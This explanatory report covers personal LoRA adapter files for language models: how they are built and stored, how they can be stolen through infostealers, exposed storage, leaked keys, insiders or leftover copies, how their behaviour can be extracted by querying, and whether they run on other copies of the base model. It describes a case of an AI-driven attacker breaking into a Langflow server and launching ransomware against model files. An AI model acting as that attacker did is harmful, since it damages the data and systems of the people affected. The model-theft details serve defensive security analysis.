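# Security of personal adapter files for language models: theft, reuse on other copies of the base model, and encryption

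## What is a personal adapter file?

A personal adapter file is a small file of trained numbers that adjusts a large language model's answers to fit one person's style, habits or preferences. It works only when loaded alongside the model, which is much larger and shared by all users. The file usually takes up a few megabytes, about as much as a phone photo, and can be copied like any other file.

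A language model is a program that generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picking one, and repeating. Most of the computation is multiplication by matrices, which are large tables of numbers called weights. Training on a huge body of text sets the weights and produces the base model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights, is an open-weight model because Meta lets anyone download and run it. Other companies keep the weights of their main models on their own servers.

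There are two broad ways to fit such a model to a person. Software can store facts about the user as text and paste the relevant ones into the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Or someone can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that train one small add-on for all users, on everyone's combined data, from systems that train one for each user. Only the second kind produces a file that belongs to a single person.

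### How LoRA makes the file small

Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, so each fine-tuned copy is as large as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020 with 175 billion weights, that meant 350 GB a copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the old weights as they are and training a small correction to them. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. For a single weight matrix the formula is

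W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

W₀ is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. Training leaves it unchanged and adjusts only B, which has d rows and r columns, and A, which has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. W is the matrix that the personalised model in effect uses.

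When the model runs, W₀ multiplies a list of k numbers as before. The adapter uses the same list in a separate calculation, in which A reduces the k numbers to r and B expands those r numbers to d. The software scales the result and adds it to the output of W₀. At rank 4, everything the adapter contributes at that point has to pass through four numbers. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is itself of low rank, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, where the full matrices had a rank of 12,288.

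Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model until the first update. After training, the operator can permanently add the product of B and A to W₀ ("merging"), which does not slow the model down but produces another full-size model. The operator can also keep A and B separate, so that one copy of the base model can serve many adapters in turn. Hu and colleagues reported that a GPT-3 adapter of rank 4 on two matrices per layer took 35 MB, so a hundred adapted models needed about 354 GB in total instead of 35 TB.

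The figure of "a few megabytes" comes from the same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B, with a rank-4 adapter on the query and value matrices. Both matrices belong to attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens.

| Matrix | Numbers in, numbers out | Size of A | Size of B | Total per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 in, 4,096 out | 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 | 4,096 × 4 = 16,384 | 32,768 |
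| Value | 4,096 in, 1,024 out | 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 | 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 | 20,480 |

The adapter has 53,248 numbers in each of the model's 32 layers, or 1,703,936 in total, which take up 3.4 MB at two bytes each. The base model takes up about 16 GB at the same precision, nearly 5,000 times as much. The adapter's size is proportional to its rank, and adapting all four attention matrices instead of two would double it.

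### What else sits in the user directory

Other personal files often accompany the adapter. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a Microsoft AI design that keeps user data out of the shared weights. Each user has a directory of about 2 to 5 MB that holds a rank-4 personal adapter, a set of steering vectors and a list of routing preferences.

An adapter also needs a configuration file so that software can apply the numbers in A and B to the right parts of the model. Hugging Face's widely used PEFT library is named after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. Its configuration file is a short text file with the rank, α, the names of the adapted matrices and usually the name of the base model. Apple identified the base model more strictly for its own adapters. According to a developer's August 2025 report on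 the Apple Developer Forums, the package carried a 40-character signature of the base model, which the operating system compared with the installed model when loading the adapter.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal state at a chosen layer. To make one, a developer runs the model on pairs of answers, one in a style the user likes and one in a style the user dislikes, and takes the average difference in the internal state. Later, the software multiplies that difference by a strength setting and adds it to the internal state for every token. Schneider and colleagues add vectors at layers 12, 16 and 20, for traits such as formality, wordiness and technical depth. In Llama-3.1-8B the internal state has 4,096 numbers, so three vectors at two bytes per number take up about 24 KB, less than a hundredth of the adapter's size.

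Routing preferences are smaller still. The Microsoft system has four shared adapters for subject areas (security, code, data and general), and a small classifier sets each adapter's share in the mix for each question. The user's file adds four numbers that adjust these shares. Suppose the classifier gives security a share of 0.40 and the user's preference for security is 0.2. The system halves the preference, adds it to get 0.50, and rescales all four shares to sum to one, which leaves security at about 0.45.

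When a question comes in, the software picks the mix, adjusts it, combines the shared adapters with the personal one, attaches the steering vectors and starts generating. Schneider and colleagues did not test the personal parts one at a time, so nobody yet knows whether someone who copied only the 24 KB of steering vectors would get most of the personalisation or very little.

### How the training data decide the content

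Two adapters of identical size can hold quite different things about a person, depending on what went into the training.

The standard reference is OPPU (One PEFT Per User), which Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. OPPU trains each user's adapter on that user's own history. If the history consists of inputs and responses, such as film descriptions and the tags the user gave them, the adapter is trained to reproduce the responses. If it is only text, such as old tweets, the adapter is trained to predict each next token. Before any personal training, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on other users' data to teach it the task, and merged the result into the weights. An OPPU adapter therefore adjusts this fine-tuned model rather than the Llama-2-7B that Meta published.

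The tests of OPPU covered seven tasks, each with the 100 users who had the longest histories. The average history ranged from about 56 items for film tagging to about 960 for product ratings. A personal adapter alone raised accuracy at film tagging from 0.478 to 0.600. For paraphrasing tweets in the user's style, it raised a word-overlap score only from 0.527 to 0.539, while pasting a single old tweet into the prompt scored 0.568.

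Tan and colleagues also compared different users' adapters using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.7, so each file is partly common to everyone who did the task and partly specific to its owner. If the training runs began from the same random numbers in A, that may explain some of the overlap.

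Other systems train on a user's choices between answers. Schneider and colleagues use direct preference optimisation, in which each example is a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. An adapter trained this way mostly stores the user's preferences, but if an answer mentions the user's job or illness, that information is in the training data too. The directory sizes in that experiment are real measurements, but the four users were synthetic (a security expert, a casual coder, a data analyst and a general user), so the adapters contained no real person's details.

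A personal adapter can also be trained on conversations. *Per-User Multi-LoRA* (2026), an independent research note, describes PLUM, an Apple research method that turns a user's past chats into question-and-answer pairs and trains an adapter on them. The adapter is meant to help the model recall what it and the user discussed, more than to capture the user's style. PLUM answered 81.5% of questions correctly across 100 conversations.

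### Adapters without per-user training

Training a file for every user takes a lot of computing time and storage. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reports that, for product ratings, OPPU needs about 20 minutes on one graphics card and 17 MB of storage per user. A million users would need 17 TB of storage and about 38 years of computing on a single card.

PER-PCS, an alternative to OPPU, builds a new user's adapter from other people's. It groups users by similarity and trains full adapters for the most active member of each group, assuming those people agree to share. It then splits the adapters by layer into pieces, each a single pair of B and A, and trains a small selector for each piece. To serve a new user, the system runs that person's history through the model, scores the available pieces at every layer, and blends the best matches, with no further training. It stores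 only a list of piece numbers and mixing weights for that person, which is 38 times smaller than an OPPU adapter. In classification tasks, PER-PCS reached about 99% of OPPU's performance. The list is useless without the shared pool of pieces, but that pool contains weights trained on the histories of the people who shared.

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate an adapter from a text profile, which contains a summary of the user and a few relevant items from their history. A separate model first turns the profile into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork takes that list, together with a marker for the layer and the matrix, and outputs A and B for that position. Generating a full adapter takes 0.57 seconds, compared with 20.44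 seconds for OPPU on the same equipment. (The 20 minutes above came from a different set-up and a task with very long histories.) The hypernetwork was trained once, which took about seven and a half hours. Tan and colleagues point out that the generated weights are a compressed form of the profile, and that someone might reverse-engineer them.

*Per-User Multi-LoRA* also describes a method that takes a document as input instead of a profile. Doc-to-LoRA, from the company Sakana AI, converts the document into a rank-8 adapter in under a second. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt, at 83.5% of the quality it reaches when the prompt includes the full text. So far Sakana AI has shown this only on a small model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion weights.

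### Where the file lives, and what kind of access that gives

Some adapters never leave the owner's device. Cohen's *The world’s first AI ‘SoulMate’ learns and adapts to you in real-time* describes SoulMate, a chip from the Korean university KAIST that runs a Llama model with one billion weights on a mobile device and updates a LoRA adapter there from the user's feedback. Ordinary phones can also train adapters, though slowly. MPost's *Tether Launches Cross-Platform BitNet LoRA Framework Enabling Billion-Parameter AI Training* reports that training on about 300 short documents took a Samsung S25 about an hour and 18 minutes for a model of the same size. On a laptop, the adapter is stored in an ordinary folder.

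With a hosted service, the provider keeps the file, usually in more than one copy. The permanent copy is in cloud storage. When the user sends a request, the server copies the adapter to its disk, then to main memory, and then to the graphics card's memory, where it stays for a while in case the user writes again. The server can keep it loaded because it can hold many adapters at once and apply a different one to each request.

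Where an adapter is stored determines what other people can do with it. Someone who can only send inputs to the personalised model and read its outputs has black-box access, and the provider can log those inputs, limit their number or block them. Someone who has the weights has white-box access and can inspect every weight, compute the exact probability that the model assigns to any sentence, and run the model as often as they like without being monitored. White-box access to a personalised model requires both the adapter and the base model. If the base is an open-weight model, anyone can download its 16 GB of weights for free, so the adapter, a few megabytes in the user directory, is the only part that is not already public. If the base is a closed model, the adapter alone does not give white-box access, because it only modifies weights that the person does not have.

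### Which products use per-user adapters

Few products use personal adapters, and none of the large assistants appears to. Their personalisation works with text. Banyan Hill's *The End of One-Size-Fits-All AI*, an investor newsletter and so not a strong source, describes both ChatGPT and Claude as storing information from past conversations and using it later. This doesn't require changing any weights. A provider could train adapters without announcing it, but there is no public sign of this.

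Businesses commonly use adapters for tasks rather than for individual users. Despite its title, the note *Per-User Multi-LoRA* has no per-user adapters among its production cases. Those cases include Convirza, which analyses call-centre conversations with more than 60 adapters for different performance indicators, and the delivery company DoorDash, which fine-tunes adapters for tasks but personalises by retrieving text. Hosting companies would support per-user adapters. Fireworks AI advertises hundreds of adapters on one base model for "users, user segments or use cases", while Cerebras presents its version as a way for teams to specialise a model for their applications.

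Apple came closest to putting adapters on ordinary people's devices. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) announced that app developers could train LoRA adapters for the model built into Apple's operating systems. These adapters taught the model skills for an app, according to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page, and were not specific to any user. In June 2026, a developer asked on Apple's forum, in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, for a version of the toolkit to match the upcoming operating system, and was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27.

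Open-source projects and hobbyists have built personal models. Mindverse's *Second Me* is a prototype that people train and host on their own machines. It trains automatically on a person's documents, and *AI-native Memory 2.0* (2025) describes the resulting personal model as the core of a larger system. On Hugging Face, EquilStable offers *MeetMe V1*, a LoRA version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, as a "Personal AI" that anyone can download. The most ambitious plans are still research. Mind Lab's *On the Scaling of PEFT* (2026) proposes millions of lasting personal adapters on a shared base model with a trillion weights. Each adapter would hold preferences, skills and tool habits, while facts and documents would mostly stay in a separate memory.

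Maintenance is one reason personal adapters have not spread. An adapter fits one version of one base model, so a provider with a million personal adapters must run a million training jobs every time it upgrades the base model. *Cohort-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), a practitioner's essay, recommends training for three to eight groups of customers instead.

The benefit also varies by task. In the hypernetwork study, which used a newer base model and randomly chosen users, OPPU adapters raised accuracy at sorting news from 0.653 to 0.781, but made tweet paraphrasing slightly worse than it was without personalisation. Averaged over the classification tasks, OPPU scored 0.568, and a written profile in the prompt scored 0.565. The written profile also still works after the provider replaces the base model.

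## How could the file be stolen or copied?

No theft of a personal adapter seems to be on public record. This is weak evidence of safety, because so few products use personal adapters that thieves have had few to steal. Criminals do steal other AI files from the same kinds of laptops, servers and accounts, and those cases give a fair idea of how an adapter would be stolen.

### Malware on the user's device

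Any program that runs under the owner's account can normally read an adapter file on a laptop. Malicious programs called infostealers use this kind of access to search a computer for passwords, login tokens and other valuable files, and upload what they find to the attacker.

The closest real case involves OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's own machine and stores its settings and memory in a folder there. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, reported that an infostealer had copied a user's OpenClaw files. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer told The Hacker News, a security news site, that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer in use since late 2018.

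The stolen configuration file, openclaw.json, held the victim's email address, the location of the workspace folder and a gateway token, which works like a password for connecting to the assistant. The thief could have connected from outside if the assistant's network port was open to the internet. A second file, device.json, held the device's private key, which would let the thief sign messages as the victim's device and perhaps reach encrypted logs or paired cloud services. The thief also took soul.md, which tells the assistant how to behave, and the assistant's memory files. From the instructions in soul.md, Hudson Rock inferred that the memory files probably contained daily logs, private messages and calendar entries. Hudson Rock described what a thief could do with these files but did not report that anyone had done it.

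The malware searched broadly for certain file extensions and folder names, and had no component written for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock says it took the OpenClaw files inadvertently, but also gives ".openclaw" as an example of the folder names it searched for, so someone may have added that name deliberately.

The same malware could steal an adapter, since it needs only a readable file in a predictable place. But an adapter is of no use without the base model, whereas anyone can open MEMORY.md in a text editor. An adapter also contains no password or key that opens another account.

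The malware's collection rules determine whether a sweep picks up an adapter. Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* explains that these rules can specify folders, file names, extensions, search depth and maximum file size. A sweep for text documents would miss an adapter in the usual .safetensors format, but one that copies the adapter's whole folder would take it unless the file was over the size limit. Many operators can change the rules remotely. If a personal-adapter product became popular, they could add its folder to the rules and start collecting adapters from computers they had already infected.

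Infostealers have also collected data from other AI tools since the OpenClaw case. Rubín, who works for the security company Gen, lists several that collect local data from coding assistants such as Claude, Cursor and Cline. One of them, CallbackBeaver, appeared in more than 5,000 samples in 30 days. In October 2026, *Warden Stealer* (Krejsa and Rubín) described another with "an appetite for AI agent data". The same month, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reported that the Aoki infostealer, which had targeted browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers earlier in the year, now also stole the credential and session files of AI assistants.

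People who experiment with local models are exposed to malware because they routinely download files from strangers and run the scripts that come with them. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that impersonated an OpenAI model and told users to run a loading script, which installed an infostealer on Windows machines. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated that number. Researchers found six more repositories with a similar script, most of them posing as versions of popular open-weight models.

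Ordinary criminals probably won't look for adapters, mainly because they can resell a stolen login or run up usage on it, while a stranger's adapter has no obvious buyer. On a laptop, the chats and documents used for training are also often on the same disk, and they are easier to read. The more likely thieves are operators who collect adapters by accident and people interested in one particular owner.

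### Exposed storage and backups

A provider's storage is a more attractive target for adapter theft than a user's laptop because it holds many users' adapters in one place, usually without the original text that a thief could take from a laptop instead. Attackers can find a server they didn't know about by scanning the internet for machines that respond.

Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find usable models, try stolen keys or find exposed configuration files. These attackers wanted free computing. An open model server lets them use the model but doesn't necessarily expose the adapter file, although careless server settings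 can. A configuration file is more useful to someone trying to steal an adapter, since it may contain the password to the storage where the adapter is kept.

In the closest documented case to an attack on adapters, the attacker destroyed files instead of copying them. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes how an AI-driven attacker broke into a server in July 2026 through Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models. A flaw in older versions of Langflow let anyone run code on the server without logging in. The attacker searched for cloud keys and database passwords, then found a control channel that gave it full control of the host machine. In under five and a half minutes, it wrote a working script that used this channel. It then launched ENCFORGE, ransomware that encrypts files and demands payment for the key.

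ENCFORGE targets about 180 file types, including .safetensors. Its help text uses "*.lora" as an example of how to add more, so its maker evidently had adapters in mind. Clark found no networking code in the program and no sign that the attacker took any data. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) adds that the researchers disclosed a single session, with no named victim and no other known use of the program. But a program has to read a file to encrypt it, so the attacker could have used the same access to copy every adapter on the machine.

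Backups are the standard protection against ransomware, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. They also tend to remain after the original is deleted. Last month's version of a user's personal adapter may still be in an archive with weaker access rules than the live system.

### Stolen keys and sessions

A thief with a cloud-storage key can download files directly. Aoki collects credentials for Amazon Web Services, and the Langflow attacker searched for cloud keys of any kind. The damage depends on which files the key can access. A serving system needs to fetch any user's adapter quickly, so the simplest design gives it one key to all of them. If that key leaks, every user's adapter is exposed.

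A stolen login session gives an attacker less than a stolen adapter file. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Warning*, reports that infostealers were taking logged-in Claude browser sessions, which attackers used to get into paid accounts and use the victims' allowances. If a service with personal adapters had the same problem, the intruder would have black-box access. They could talk to the victim's personalised model but could not download the adapter unless the service offered an export button. Multi-factor authentication may not help here because, as Rubín points out, the victim has already passed the check.

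Such sessions are easy to get. Okta, which sells login software, analysed a batch of stolen data that someone released for free on Telegram on August 2, 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines and included passwords, session tokens and API keys. One victim had downloaded a doctored copy of a computer game, and what was stolen from them included ChatGPT session data.

### Insiders

Some of a provider's employees can reach the storage because they maintain it. The published defences against insiders concern the base model. Anthropic says that the stricter "ASL-3" security it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 requires two people to authorise access to model weights. It also says that it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls to protect model weights against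 organised cybercrime and insiders. The research institute thinks an organisation could put them in place within six to 12 months.

The two-person rule is practical for a base model because staff seldom need to access the file. Personal adapters change whenever the provider retrains them, and the server loads them throughout the day, so nobody can approve each load by hand. A provider could let the serving software read adapters automatically and require a second person's approval only when an employee wants to open one, but then an employee who controls the serving software can read adapters without that approval.

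### Plaintext copies left by software

Even if the provider encrypts the stored adapter, the software has to decrypt it before the graphics card can use it. A simple program does this by writing a decrypted copy to a temporary folder and passing the folder's name to the library that loads adapters. If the program crashes, or its author forgot to make it delete the copy, the copy stays there. Hugging Face's standard library keeps what it downloads in a cache folder in the user's home directory, so deleting an adapter from a project folder may leave another copy on the disk. Training programs often save intermediate versions of the adapter as well. An adapter can also leak in transit during training, even under protocols designed to keep it private.

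A merged model is a less obvious copy. Merging adds the adapter to the base weights, so the small file seems to be gone. But if the base is an open-weight model, anyone with the merged version can subtract the original:

W − W₀ = (α/r) · B · A

The result has rank r, and a standard factorisation splits it into two small matrices. These differ from the original B and A but have the same product, apart from rounding errors. Anyone who finds an old merged model in a test folder and knows which base it came from can therefore recover the adapter.

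There is no survey of how often adapter software leaves such copies, but AI assistants have a poor record of protecting comparable files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* mentions security specialists' concern that OpenClaw stored secrets in plaintext, and Rubín found that coding assistants sometimes do so in predictable places. Rubín also warns that encryption can protect less than it appears to. An infostealer may still get the data if the key is stored beside the encrypted file, or if the application unlocks it for any program the user runs.

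### Why size matters

On all of these routes, the thief has to get the data out, which is far easier with an adapter than with a base model. The times in the table are for a slow connection of 1 MB per second. A faster one would shorten them all by the same factor.

| Data | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| One rank-4 adapter | 3.4 MB | 3.4 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B base model | 16 GB | about 4.5 hours |
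| One million adapters | 3.4 TB | about 39 days |

If the base model is open-weight, an attacker only needs to copy the 3.4 MB adapter file from the victim's system. Ordinary infostealers already take amounts of data on a similar scale, averaging about 1.2 MB per machine in Okta's batch.

AI laboratories use the size of their weights as a defence. Anthropic uses "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its models. A thief who copies a very large file has to use a lot of bandwidth or take a long time, and either gives the security team a chance to notice and block the traffic. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and did not publish the limit. It expected to eventually set the limit so low that copying the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. In its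 longer report on these measures, Anthropic conceded that the first implementation would almost certainly be imperfect.

A limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect a single adapter, because any connection that lets a server send its users pictures or documents will also carry a 3.4 MB adapter. Bulk theft is easier to detect, but about 4,700 adapters add up to the 16 GB of the base model, so an alarm that goes off only at that volume would miss the theft of several thousand people's files.

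Counting files would detect theft better than counting bytes. A serving system normally loads an adapter because its owner has just sent a request, so a provider could look for loads without a matching request. This would catch someone who copies adapters one at a time, however slowly, unless the thief can also fake the requests or edit the logs.

If the base model is closed, the bandwidth limit indirectly protects adapters, because a thief also needs the base weights, which the limit protects.

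### Copying the behaviour without the file

An attacker who can't access the file may still be able to imitate it by sending the personalised model many inputs, recording its outputs, and training a new adapter to give the same outputs. Security researchers call this model extraction. The new file contains different numbers from the original but behaves similarly.

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on LoRA adapters for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It did not test any language models. Each target was ViT-Base, a standard vision model, with a rank-4 adapter for one collection of pictures (bird species, everyday objects, indoor scenes, dishes or flowers). The attacker knew the class names but had none of the training pictures, and could send 10,000 queries.

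The attacker uses a language model to write varied descriptions of each class and an image generator to turn them into pictures. The attacker then trains a first imitation of the victim model on ten pictures per class, using the class named in each description as the label, without querying the victim model. Next, the attacker generates more pictures and classifies them with the imitation. If the prediction matches the class in the description with at least 95% confidence, the attacker keeps that label without a query. The attacker queries the victim model on the pictures where the imitation is least confident, retrains the imitation on both the pictures it labeled and those the victim model labeled, and repeats the cycle until the queries run out.

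Wang and colleagues tried this with the victim's own base model and with another ViT-Base that was pre-trained differently. The percentages in brackets give the imitation's accuracy as a share of the victim's, which they call the attack success rate.

| Pictures | Victim's accuracy | Imitation, same base | Imitation, different base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.1% | 73.2% (83%) | 50.1% (57%) |
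| Objects | 94.5% | 89.3% (95%) | 65.0% (69%) |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.6% (97%) | 65.1% (76%) |
| Dishes | 91.1% | 80.6% (88%) | 44.5% (49%) |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 87.5% (89%) | 61.2% (62%) |

The best result with a different base model is 76.09%. The abstract gives the top result as 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", but that figure comes from indoor scenes with the same base. With the same base, sending the victim model 10,000 generated pictures worked better for birds and flowers than choosing the queries carefully.

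Returning only the chosen class, without the victim's confidence scores, made the attack somewhat weaker. For birds, with the same base and the simple version of the attack, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 67.0%. Wang and colleagues also tried a defence in which the owner trains two accurate adapters whose outputs differ as much as possible, and picks one at random for each query. This reduced an older attack's accuracy on birds from 70.9% to 20.8%, but reduced that of the attack with selected queries by only 9.6 percentage points. With a personal adapter, the defence would also make the assistant's manner change at random from one answer to the next.

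It is hard to say how well this would work on a personal adapter. The success rate measures whether the imitation classifies pictures correctly, and a bird's species is the same whatever the victim model outputs. Some of the imitation's accuracy comes from the generated pictures and their labels rather than from the victim model. A person's writing style has no public set of correct answers, so the attacker would have to learn all of it from the model's replies. But a reply of several hundred words gives the attacker much more information than a class label.

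The basic procedure works on text. Google describes a common technique called distillation, in which people question a language model about a subject and fine-tune another model on the answers. Google forbids distilling its Gemini models without permission and tries to detect it. Nobody seems to have published a test of how many questions it takes to copy one user's adapter.

The attacker would also need a way to ask the model the questions. They could use a stolen session, but the provider can easily notice and limit thousands of queries from one account. People who put a chatbot of themselves online give others this access voluntarily. Encrypting the file doesn't help in either case, because the attacker never needs to open or copy it.

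## Will a stolen file run on another copy of the same base model?

An ordinary personal adapter runs on any identical copy of the base model, on any machine and under any account. The personalised model uses the weights W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A. The stolen directory contains B, A, α and r, and anyone can download W₀ if the base model is open-weight. With the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), prompt format and generation settings, the thief's copy computes the same probabilities as the original. The formula has no term for a user name or a device. A provider could add one, for instance by making the adapter depend on a secret key, but standard LoRA doesn't include one.

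People routinely run adapters made by others on their own copies of a base model. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 12,000 LoRA models on Hugging Face by the end of 2023, some with over 100,000 downloads a month. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly 1,000 user-uploaded adapters for one Llama model. The attacker described in *LoRA-Leak* can do this just as easily by looking up the base model's name in the adapter's metadata, downloading that model, and running the two together.

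### A two-by-two example

Suppose the last matrix of a tiny model turns two input numbers into scores for two greetings, "Hi" and "Dear", and the model picks the greeting with the higher score. W₀ has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 1). The user's adapter has rank 1, where A is the row (−1, 1), B is the column (2, −1), and α/r is 1.

For the input (1, 2), W₀ gives 1 + 2 = 3 for "Hi" and 2 + 2 = 4 for "Dear", so the base model picks "Dear". A reduces the same input to −1 + 2 = 1, and B expands that to (2, −1). Adding these to the base model's scores gives 5 and 3, so the personalised model picks "Hi". The same numbers give 5 and 3 on any other computer.

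The table shows what happens when the adapter stays the same and the base model changes.

| Base model | Input | W₀ gives | Adapter adds | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | (1, 2) | (3, 4) | (2, −1) | (5, 3) | Hi |
| Slightly rounded: rows (1.1, 0.9) and (2, 1.1) | (1, 2) | (2.9, 4.2) | (2, −1) | (4.9, 3.2) | Hi |
| This matrix retrained: rows (0, 1) and (2, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 6) | (2, −1) | (4, 5) | Dear |
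| Earlier layers retrained | (2, 1) | (3, 5) | (−2, 1) | (1, 6) | Dear |

Rounding changes the scores slightly but does not change the choice. If someone retrains the matrix itself, the adapter still pushes towards "Hi" by the same amount, but that is no longer enough. Retraining the earlier layers does more damage because they now produce (2, 1) for the same text. This reverses the sign of the adapter's correction, so it pushes towards the greeting the user dislikes. A real model has dozens of layers, and each one's output feeds the next.

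Two programs can compute different numbers from identical weights. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) lists rounding and differences between the programs' kernels (the routines that run on a graphics card) as separate sources of mismatch. The effect of kernel differences is small, but a test of whether an adapter works on another copy of the base model has to allow for it.

### Two different claims about stolen directories

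Schneider and colleagues write in the limitations of their Microsoft design that someone could load a stolen user directory on a local copy of an open model, including either of the two they tested. They call non-transferability a hypothesis that needs cross-model experiments and warn against assuming it.

That passage confuses reusing an adapter on the same base model with transferring it to a different one. Reuse on the same model follows from the arithmetic above, and no experiment on other models could make it less likely. Whether an adapter for Llama can be made to work on, say, Qwen is a separate, open question. A provider who reads only that transfer is "a hypothesis" could wrongly conclude that a stolen file might be useless, even though the thief can download the base model it was made for.

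### Near matches

A thief needs a near match only when the exact base model is unavailable, such as when the provider runs a privately modified version of a public model. OPPU's adapters, for instance, fit a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, so a thief with only Meta's published weights would have slightly wrong values throughout W₀. Most experiments test the opposite direction, moving adapters from an original model to an updated one, so they give only a rough idea of how much performance the thief would lose.

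Operators often quantise a model, rounding its weights so that they take up less memory. *LoftQ* (2023) notes that a rounded matrix plus a new adapter that adds nothing already differs from the original matrix. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), an adapter trained on a rounded base also learns to offset the rounding errors. On an unrounded copy, that part of the adapter corrects errors that aren't there.

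A stolen adapter probably loses little accuracy on a copy of the base model rounded to moderate precision. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux* reports that one 4-bit method lowers the score of LLaMA-7B, without any adapter, by roughly one point on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Tran and Yu measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Rounding the weights to eight bits raised it to between 12 and 21 times the level for two programs that both used 16 bits. That level was very small, so the increase is little evidence of whether a user would notice. Extreme rounding causes a larger loss. *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization* (2025) found that sharing one adapter among several versions of RoBERTa-Large, at 2.5 to 4 bits per weight, made sentiment classification much less accurate than using a separate adapter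 for each.

The thief can usually avoid the problem by converting the public weights to the same format the victim used. Schneider and colleagues used NF4, a standard 4-bit format that anyone can apply. The thief is more likely to damage the adapter by merging it into the rounded weights. Tran and Yu explain that when software merges an adapter into a rounded matrix and rounds again, only changes larger than half a rounding step survive. If the rounded values are 0.1 apart, for example, adding 0.03 to one of them has no effect after rounding. Keeping the adapter's matrices, A and B, separate from the base weights preserves these small changes.

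**Later versions and fine-tuned derivatives.** In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied how to carry a phone's personalisation through a model upgrade. Their experiment comes closest to measuring what happens when someone reuses a stolen personal adapter. They trained rank-16 adapters for 19 people on Qwen3-4B to predict which of 15 tags each person would give a film. They then copied the adapters to a refreshed version of the model with the same architecture and vocabulary but different weights.

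An older test suggests that a stolen file is more likely to work on another version of the base model. *PortLLM* (2024) trained adapters for general tasks on Mistral-7B and moved them to a version further trained on OpenOrca, a public set of instructions and answers.

| Test | Adapter on its own base | Same adapter on the changed base | Changed base without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal film tags (Chen and colleagues) | 58.9% | 51.6% | 44.5%, with a non-personal tagging adapter |
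| Yes-or-no questions (*PortLLM*) | 91.0% | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| Pronoun puzzles (*PortLLM*) | 83.1% | 83.1% | 57.7% |
| School mathematics (*PortLLM*) | 34.0% | 41.3% | 15.2% |

The copied film adapters were less accurate for 18 of the 19 people, and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Personal adapters retrained on the refreshed model reached 58.3% accuracy, so a plain copy kept about half of the gain from personal training on that model. That could still be enough for a thief, although it is a poor result for the phone's owner.

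The tasks in *PortLLM* have the same correct answers for everyone, and the extra training made the base model better at some of them. A model can't learn one particular person's tag preferences from a public data set, so the film result is the better guide to personal adapters.

Even on general tasks, results are mixed. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, also moved adapters to a model with further training on OpenOrca, a version of Llama-3.1-8B. At its normal strength, the old adapter gave only 35.6% accuracy at sorting newsgroup posts by topic and 52.4% on MMLU. When they nearly doubled the adapter's strength and scaled down the change in the base model, accuracy rose to 77.2% and 73.4%. *PortLLM* included the same model and training data in its tests and found little or no loss, though on other tasks. The reason for the disagreement is unclear.

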